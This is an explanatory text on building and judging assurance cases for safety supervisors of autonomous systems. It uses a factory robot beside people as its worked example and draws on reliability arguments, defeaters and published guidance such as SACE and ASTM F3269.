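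Proof and complete testing cover every input, so they count as evidence of perfection. A thousand successful trials are much weaker evidence, because a supervisor that fails once in a million demands would almost certainly pass them too. *p*B then covers the doubt that the proof or test suite leaves open. For illustration, the factory might allow 0.5% for a mistake in the specification, 0.3% for one in the code around the supervisor and 0.2% for one in the tools, which puts *p*B at 1% at most. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for the most thoroughly analysed software. If a test then reveals a dangerous failure, *p*B becomes 1, regardless of the proof.

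Confidence in the code also makes failure-free runs more informative. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure has only about an even chance of surviving another *n* if engineers know nothing else about it. If they were already 95% confident that it had no faults, they can expect about 10*n* more hours without a failure. A test of 10,000 hours could then support a first year in which all the installed systems together run 100,000 hours, and that year's experience could support the next. Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised this approach for exposing early users to more risk, although Bloomfield and Rushby say he accepts it where there is good evidence before the first year begins.

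### Doubts about the number

Nobody knows *p*A or *p*B exactly, and an engineer's estimates of the two may be linked. If the planner fails in testing because its developers misunderstood where people walk, the supervisor's developers may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* that both sides share such a fault, and assume that the system then always fails:

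*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B

They suggest one in 100,000 for *C*, also the limit British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common causes. With the values above, the total is about two in 100,000, and half comes from *C*. Making the supervisor a hundred times less likely to be imperfect would reduce the total only to about one in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, the factory would gain more from checking the requirements again than from another proof about the code.

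A more basic objection is that a probability of imperfection is hard to measure. The factory has one supervisor, not an urn full of them, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. Trials do not settle the matter. Zhao and colleagues report that, for an engineer who makes the most cautious assumptions, even infinitely many successes may not raise confidence in perfection, because a tiny failure rate would explain them equally well. They propose claiming only that B is "quasi-perfect", with a failure rate below some small number ε. The bound becomes

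ε × (1 − *p*B) + *p*A × *p*B

If ε is one in a million, the factory's bound rises only from 10 to 11 in a million. Tests can support this weaker claim more easily, but the engineer still has to supply some starting belief.

Perfection is also the wrong word for much of what a supervisor does, because a supervisor can meet its specification and still act wrongly. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled and rolled violently. A monitor that treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified. The roll rates were real, and a high roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data.

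How well a property matches the real hazard varies from one demand to another, so they treat it in terms of reliability, not perfection. The factory can apply the multiplication to the supervisor's logic but not to the scanner, which will miss a person kneeling below its beam however good the proof is. Such cases need their own failure rate, measured on demands that are also hard for the planner.

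The argument also helps less with false alarms, because only the supervisor can raise one, so there is no *p*A to multiply by. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that if a false alarm could be disastrous, as on Flight 903, the probability that the supervisor is imperfect in this respect may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect supervisor would rarely raise a false alarm.

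### When the supervised system improves

A better planner creates fewer demands, which is good for safety but slows the collection of evidence. If the planner endangers somebody once a week, the factory will take 58 years to observe 2,995 real demands. If an update reduces this to once a year, observing that many will take 2,995 years.

A better planner can also make the supervisor worse at its job. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed this for human safety drivers, who sit in self-driving cars during road tests and take over when something goes wrong. The rate of failures that nobody corrects is the car's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the driver does not handle. This multiplication is valid because the share refers to the failures of that particular car. But the share changes as the car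 improves, since people find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. With illustrative figures:

| Miles between the car's failures | Share the driver fails to correct | Miles between uncorrected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 2,000,000 |

The car in the second row is ten times better than the one in the first, but testing it is twice as dangerous because it fails too rarely to keep the driver attentive and too often for an inattentive driver to be safe. A company therefore needs to supervise its drivers more closely at this stage, even though the car has improved.

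Software doesn't get bored, but it can suffer a similar decline. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without a monitor, then replayed the runs with a lidar-based monitor that could brake in the last two seconds before a crash. In heavy vehicle traffic, the second and fifth versions compared as follows:

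| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of these crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version drove better than the second on its own, but it crashed 18% more often than the second when both used the monitor. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of those that remained were too difficult for the monitor. Averaged over all traffic conditions, the monitor's success rate with the second version would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth, but the actual rate was 0.174.

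These cars were far worse than any a company would put on the road, and Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that the effect is common. With the monitor, the fifth version was still safer than the first. But one example is enough to show that a safety argument can't simply assume a constant success rate. The effect also limits the economic advantage of a supervisor, because each new planner requires a new estimate of how many accidents the supervisor prevents, even though the proof of the supervisor's code still holds.

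The factory could update that estimate using the method of Terrosi and colleagues, running the new planner in simulation without the supervisor and then replaying each accident with the supervisor turned on. To claim with 95% confidence that the supervisor fails to prevent at most 1% of accidents, the factory would need to show that it prevents all of 299 independent ones. If the planner causes an accident once in 1,000 hours, that takes 299,000 hours of operation, or 34 years for one robot running nonstop. A large bank of computers could simulate those hours much faster, but the result would apply to the factory only if the simulated people moved like the real ones.

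## Assembling and judging the assurance case

The factory now has requirements, test results, timing measurements, trial records and perhaps a proof, but someone still has to decide whether the robot may run beside people. An assurance case is the argument that connects the evidence to that decision. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common definition of a safety case, in which the argument covers one application in one operating environment. A case for the robot in one cell therefore does not cover the same robot elsewhere.

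### One argument for the factory robot

The top claim could read: "With the supervisor in place, the risk that the robot in cell 4 injures someone is acceptable." An exact version would also name the versions of the supervisor and the planner, the robot's top speed and the people who may enter. Five claims support it:

| Claim | Main evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements: a robot that meets them stops before it reaches anyone | Hazard analysis, distance calculation, search for missing and conflicting cases | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s |
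| Conformance: the installed code follows the rule table for every sequence of inputs | Complete test suite or proof, with checks on the tools | The code has no hidden states |
| Integration: braking begins within 0.15 s and the robot is stationary within 0.5 s | Tests under load, injected faults, physical trials | The brake is no more worn than it was in the trials |
| Effectiveness: the supervisor misses at most one demand in 1,000, and its own stops rarely hurt anyone | Runs with and without the supervisor, 2,995 demands without a miss | The trials resemble real demands |
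| Independence: no single fault makes the planner dangerous and disables the supervisor | A list of shared parts, with a test that disturbs each one | The list is complete |

Suppose the planner endangers somebody once a week, the supervisor misses one in 1,000 of these cases, and one miss in ten injures someone. The expected number of injuries is 52 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0052 a year, or about one every 190 years. The miss rate used here must be the rate for the dangerous cases that this planner creates.

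To establish the top claim, the case needs the rate of demands on the supervisor and a limit on acceptable risk, as well as the reduction in harm. If the planner endangered somebody every minute, about one injury a week would still occur with the same supervisor. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, because they consider the ethical, legal and social questions behind it a separate field of research.

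The five claims can also all be true while the top claim is false. Suppose the engineers measure a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and reword the integration claim to match. The new claim is true, and the code still stops the robot at 1.225 m, as its specification requires. But with that reaction time the robot needs 1.745 m. Somebody therefore has to check that the distance in one claim fits the delay in another.

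### The Adelard templates

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of argument templates at the British safety consultancy Adelard for the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Each template breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support them directly. A "side claim" explains why the smaller claims are enough to support the original claim.

One template covers a sensor that uses machine learning and has a safety monitor. Three claims support the top claim: the sensor performs as required, the guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted region, and a recovery action brings it back. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this structure unremarkable. The difficult part is justifying the side claim that the three parts work together. For example, the guards must react early enough for the recovery to succeed and must not fail for the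 same reason as the sensor.

They distinguish three kinds of guard. Environment guards check for conditions in which the learned component performs poorly, such as bad weather. Health guards examine the component's internal state, and behaviour guards check its inputs and outputs against fixed limits. In the aircraft landing study, the position and image monitors were environment guards and the internal monitor was a health guard. The factory robot's supervisor is closest to a behaviour guard, although it checks the distance to people instead of the planner's output.

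The template keeps machine learning out of the guards because a learned guard might be as hard to verify as the sensor. But even a simple guard may not detect when a small change in the input makes a learned component's output jump, if both outputs are within the permitted region. For example, a sign reader could alternate between 50 and 60 km/h, which are both possible speed limits.

Bloomfield and colleagues leave the recovery claim undeveloped because conventional engineering can support it. That is reasonable for a template about machine learning, but HSE found that actuators are often the least reliable part of a protection system. A factory that copied the template without adding its own argument about the brake would omit one of the most likely causes of a missed demand.

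### Two defeaters, one answered and one left open

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. "The scanner cannot detect someone below its beam" rebuts the claim that the supervisor detects everyone nearby. "All the trials used an upright dummy" undercuts it, because the trials are weaker evidence for the claim than they seemed, though the claim may still be true.

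To find defeaters, engineers can try to write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues also held workshops with defence staff and outside experts, and compiled a list of defeaters for monitors. It includes guards that take too long, guards so sensitive that they make the wider system unsafe, and sensors and guards that perform poorly in the same situations. As remedies, they suggest more evidence, a simpler design, a narrower claim or a different argument.

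The first of these defeaters applies to the factory. The engineers support the claim that braking begins within 0.15 seconds with trials in which it always did. An assessor notices that the planner was idle in every trial. The engineers repeat the trials with a busy planner and measure 0.35 seconds, so the claim is false. They give the supervisor its own processor, run a separate cable for the stop command and replace the worn brake. Braking then begins within 0.15 seconds in every trial.

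The longest delay they measured may not be the longest possible, so they rely on the same time limit in the motor drive that stops the robot if the supervisor crashes. Each "go" or "slow" message now carries the time of the scanner reading it is based on. The drive applies the brake once that reading is 0.16 seconds old, so braking begins within 0.20 seconds however late the supervisor is. Without the time stamp, a "go" message delayed in the network could restart the drive's timer when it arrived.

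The extra 0.05 seconds raises the threshold from 1.225 m to 1.355 m, and the robot may take 0.55 seconds to come to rest. The clocks in the scanner and the drive must also agree, which the engineers test by shifting one of them. Regular tests with a dummy must detect brake wear. This evidence resolves the defeater, but only for a revised claim.

The person kneeling below the scanner's beam is a harder case, because the planner and the supervisor both rely on that scanner. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest three defences against such common causes of failure: using a different type of input, using a separate computer, or stating openly how dependent the two systems are and allowing for that in the confidence placed in the claim. A separate computer doesn't help here, since both computers would receive the same reading. A camera with a neural network might help, but the factory has no data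 on how often it would recognise somebody kneeling.

If 1% of demands involve a kneeling person, the supervisor misses at least one demand in 100, and the factory cannot keep the claim of one in 1,000 for everyone. It could limit the claim to people standing upright and tell workers to switch the robot off before they pick anything up from the floor. People may forget this instruction, so the case should still list the defeater as open, name someone responsible for it and include the kneeling demands in the risk estimate. If that estimate exceeds the limit, the robot needs a fence or another sensor before it can run. Bloomfield and colleagues regard calculating how much doubt a defeater adds as a research topic. Engineers often rely on judgement to decide whether a defeater still matters, so they need to write down their reasons.

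### What published guidance asks for

Four documents offer guidance on such a case. SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, has eight stages, from defining the operating context to verification. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, lists objectives for autonomous systems in SCSC-153B. The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook describes methods for testers. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), F3269-21, deals specifically with supervisors, mainly for unmanned aircraft.

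| Document | What it asks for | What it leaves to the engineer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACE 1.1 | A safety case for operation inside and outside the defined context | The definition of "sufficiently safe" and the exact structure of the argument | Guidance only |
| SCSC-153B | Evidence for each objective, or reasons for treating one lightly | The structure, the methods and the meaning of words such as "appropriate" | Guidance |
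| US defence guidebook | Testing throughout a system's life, with assurance cases among the recommended methods | Which methods suit a particular programme | Guidance; "not a directive" |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Verified requirements for the monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the component that checks their inputs | The safe limits, and how much rigour each component needs | Voluntary standard |

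According to all four sources, engineers should define safe behaviour or safe limits before they judge the system. The sources also agree on much of the reasoning about supervisors. ASTM requires evidence of adequate rigour for every component except the complex function, its name for the supervised system. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes a similar design in which a conventional switch and a simple fallback provide much of the assurance, so the learned model needs less. The Department of Defense warns that a supervisor also adds verification work.

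ASTM defines a supervisor's coverage most precisely, as the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. Someone who steps out from behind a pillar half a metre from the robot is outside this coverage because the monitor can detect them but the robot can't stop in time. Someone a few metres away and below the beam is also outside it because the monitor can't detect them, even though the brake could have stopped the robot.

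ASTM also separates the limits the system must never exceed from the threshold at which the monitor acts. It counts any violation of the limits as a failure of the whole arrangement, even if the code followed its specification. But it leaves hardware and software integration to the wider development process, so a company could derive all its requirements from the standard and still need the tests under load that exposed the factory's slow reaction.

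The argument pattern in SACE includes a branch for the claim that the system remains safe outside its defined operating context, whether it got there by accident or because a person took control. Engineers could easily forget this branch. For the factory robot, it would cover maintenance, when a technician may bypass the supervisor and move the arm by hand. The pattern's top claim covers the system's whole operational life, but the activities in SACE end before deployment, so the factory would have to add its own evidence on brake tests, repairs and updates.

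Version 1.1 of SACE, issued in July 2026, mainly revised the verification stage and its argument pattern, so a team that used the 2022 version should compare that part of its case with the new version. Several projects had applied the objectives in the Safety Critical Systems Club's document by 2022, but the club did not yet consider them "proven through use".

None of the four documents is binding by itself. SACE uses "shall" only to mark the required elements of voluntary guidance, while ASTM's standard uses it for what a company must do before it can claim compliance. A regulator or customer could make either document compulsory. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active, and *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, discusses the thinking behind a revision of the standard. One author works for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and another for Boeing, but an FAA employee's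 participation does not amount to FAA approval.

The defence guidebook quotes rules that bind the Department of Defense (DoD). DoD Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires testers to confirm after each change that critical safety features have not deteriorated. The department's director of operational testing can also demand extra tests for every new or revised operating state, and a change to the table of transitions between states may lead to a new operational test of the whole system. The guidebook recommends the same principles for other autonomous systems. The factory robot is covered by machinery and workplace law, so for it these principles are good advice but not legal requirements.

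### An assessor's questions

An assessor should ask about the scope and the requirements first, because a bad answer there can make the later evidence irrelevant:

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. What exactly does the top claim cover? | "The robot is safe", with no versions, speeds or place |
| 2. Which hazard does each requirement address? | A hazard without a requirement, or a requirement that nobody can trace to a hazard |
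| 3. Where did the expected test results come from? | Somebody derived them from the code |
| 4. Is the installed program the one that engineers tested? | Different version numbers, settings or compiler options |
| 5. What do the proof or the complete tests assume, and who checked it? | "Complete" tests with no limit on the number of states |
| 6. How long does the whole chain take under load? | Average times, or times for the supervisor's decision alone |
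| 7. What happens without the supervisor? | No baseline |
| 8. Which data determined the thresholds? | The same data that produced the reported results |
| 9. What could disable both sides at once? | Separate software modules as the only evidence of independence |
| 10. Which defeaters remain open? | None, or a list that only the developers have reviewed |
| 11. What has changed since the tests? | Evidence older than the latest update, with no reason for keeping it |

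Question 3 matters because tests derived from the code can't show whether the code meets its requirement. If the programmer mistyped the stopping threshold, a tester who copies the number from the code will copy the mistake, and the faulty program will pass. The expected results have to come from the requirement or from a reference model that somebody has checked against it.

Without a baseline, the assessor cannot tell whether the trials placed any demands on the supervisor. The assessor should ask how many of the collision-free runs end in a collision when engineers switch the supervisor off, in simulation or with a dummy. If none do, the planner avoided every collision by itself.

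Tuning a threshold on the evaluation data is harder to spot, since every reported number may be accurate. Suppose a developer tries 20 unrelated versions of a monitor on ten recorded failures, and each version is worthless, with a one-half chance of catching any given failure. The chance that a single version catches at least eight of the ten is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. But the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.945^20, or about two in three. If the developer reports only the best version, it looks like a good monitor. The developer can avoid this by fixing the design and the threshold first, then testing them once on new data. The assessor should therefore ask for the dates of both steps and the results of the rejected versions.

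### Which evidence survives a change

Evidence survives a change if the change leaves its assumptions intact. The assumptions listed beside each claim therefore tell engineers where to look. For four common changes, they will usually find the following:

| Change | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New stopping threshold | Rule table, test sequences, measured delays and braking times | Distance calculation, check of the code's conditions, tests near the threshold, physical trials, false alarms |
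| New compiler | Hazard analysis, requirements, reference model | Tests of the compiled program, any proof about compiled code, timing |
| Retrained planner | Conformance, and the supervisor's timing if the planner cannot affect it | Rate of demands, missed demands, cost of false alarms, shared causes of failure |
| New operating domain | Conformance to the old specification | Hazard analysis, requirements, sensor tests, physical trials, effectiveness |

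When the factory moves its threshold from 1.225 m to 1.355 m, the seven test sequences stay the same because they consist of labels such as C and N. Only the readings that represent those labels may change. Proofs that hold for every setting, such as Rashid's, also remain valid. The engineers must still rerun the tests and check the new threshold in the code.

The direction of the change also matters. With a larger threshold the robot stops earlier, so the factory can argue that the demands it handled before would have ended at least as well. The factory still has to look for cases where stopping earlier does harm, such as when the arm blocks somebody's way out. With a smaller threshold, the earlier successes show very little, because the robot might have stopped too late in any of them had the new threshold been in place.

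A new compiler doesn't change the requirements, but it may change the machine code. Rerunning seven or 28 tests takes almost no time. CopilotVerifier's proof applies to the bitcode that one version of Clang produced, so the engineers have to repeat it for the new version. They also need to remeasure the timing, because a correct program can become slower. If all of this succeeds, they have a good reason to keep the results of the physical trials.

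A supervisor should let engineers retrain the planner with little recertification or retesting. According to ASTM, the 2021 edition allows upgrades to the complex function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. The Department of Defense similarly recommends code isolation because separating critical from noncritical software reduces the testing needed when the noncritical part changes. Both arguments are sound for conformance.

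Neither argument shows that the supervisor is still effective after the planner is retrained, because a monitor may then prevent a smaller share of crashes, as Terrosi and colleagues found. A retrained planner may also move faster, carry heavier parts or use more processing time, which would affect the stopping distance and the timing budget. The factory therefore needs to compare operation with and without the supervisor again before it repeats the claim of one missed demand in 1,000.

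The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests testing updates to learned components against a fixed collection of situations, with a minimum level of performance in each. A new planner that falls below any minimum does not go into service. The club considers this adequate for common situations but finds rare ones harder, because an update can improve everyday performance while making a rare case worse. In the factory, the collection should include people stepping out from behind the pillar, even if that seldom happens.

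A new operating domain usually invalidates more of the assurance case than any other change. Suppose the factory moves the robot to a warehouse where people drive forklifts at 3 m/s. With the revised reaction time, the distance the robot needs grows from 1.355 m to 2.125 m, because a forklift covers 1.65 m in 0.55 seconds and a walker covers 0.88 m. The code still conforms to its old specification, but that specification is now dangerous. The hazard analysis also has to start again, because a forklift that brakes suddenly for the robot may drop its load on somebody.

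The assurance case needs a separate argument for installing updates. The Safety Critical Systems Club recommends installing an update only when the system can safely stop processing its inputs, and returning to the last good version if the installation fails. For the factory robot, that means stopping the robot first and keeping the old program. But if the update was meant to fix a dangerous fault, the old version is unsafe, so the robot has to stay stopped until the new one works.
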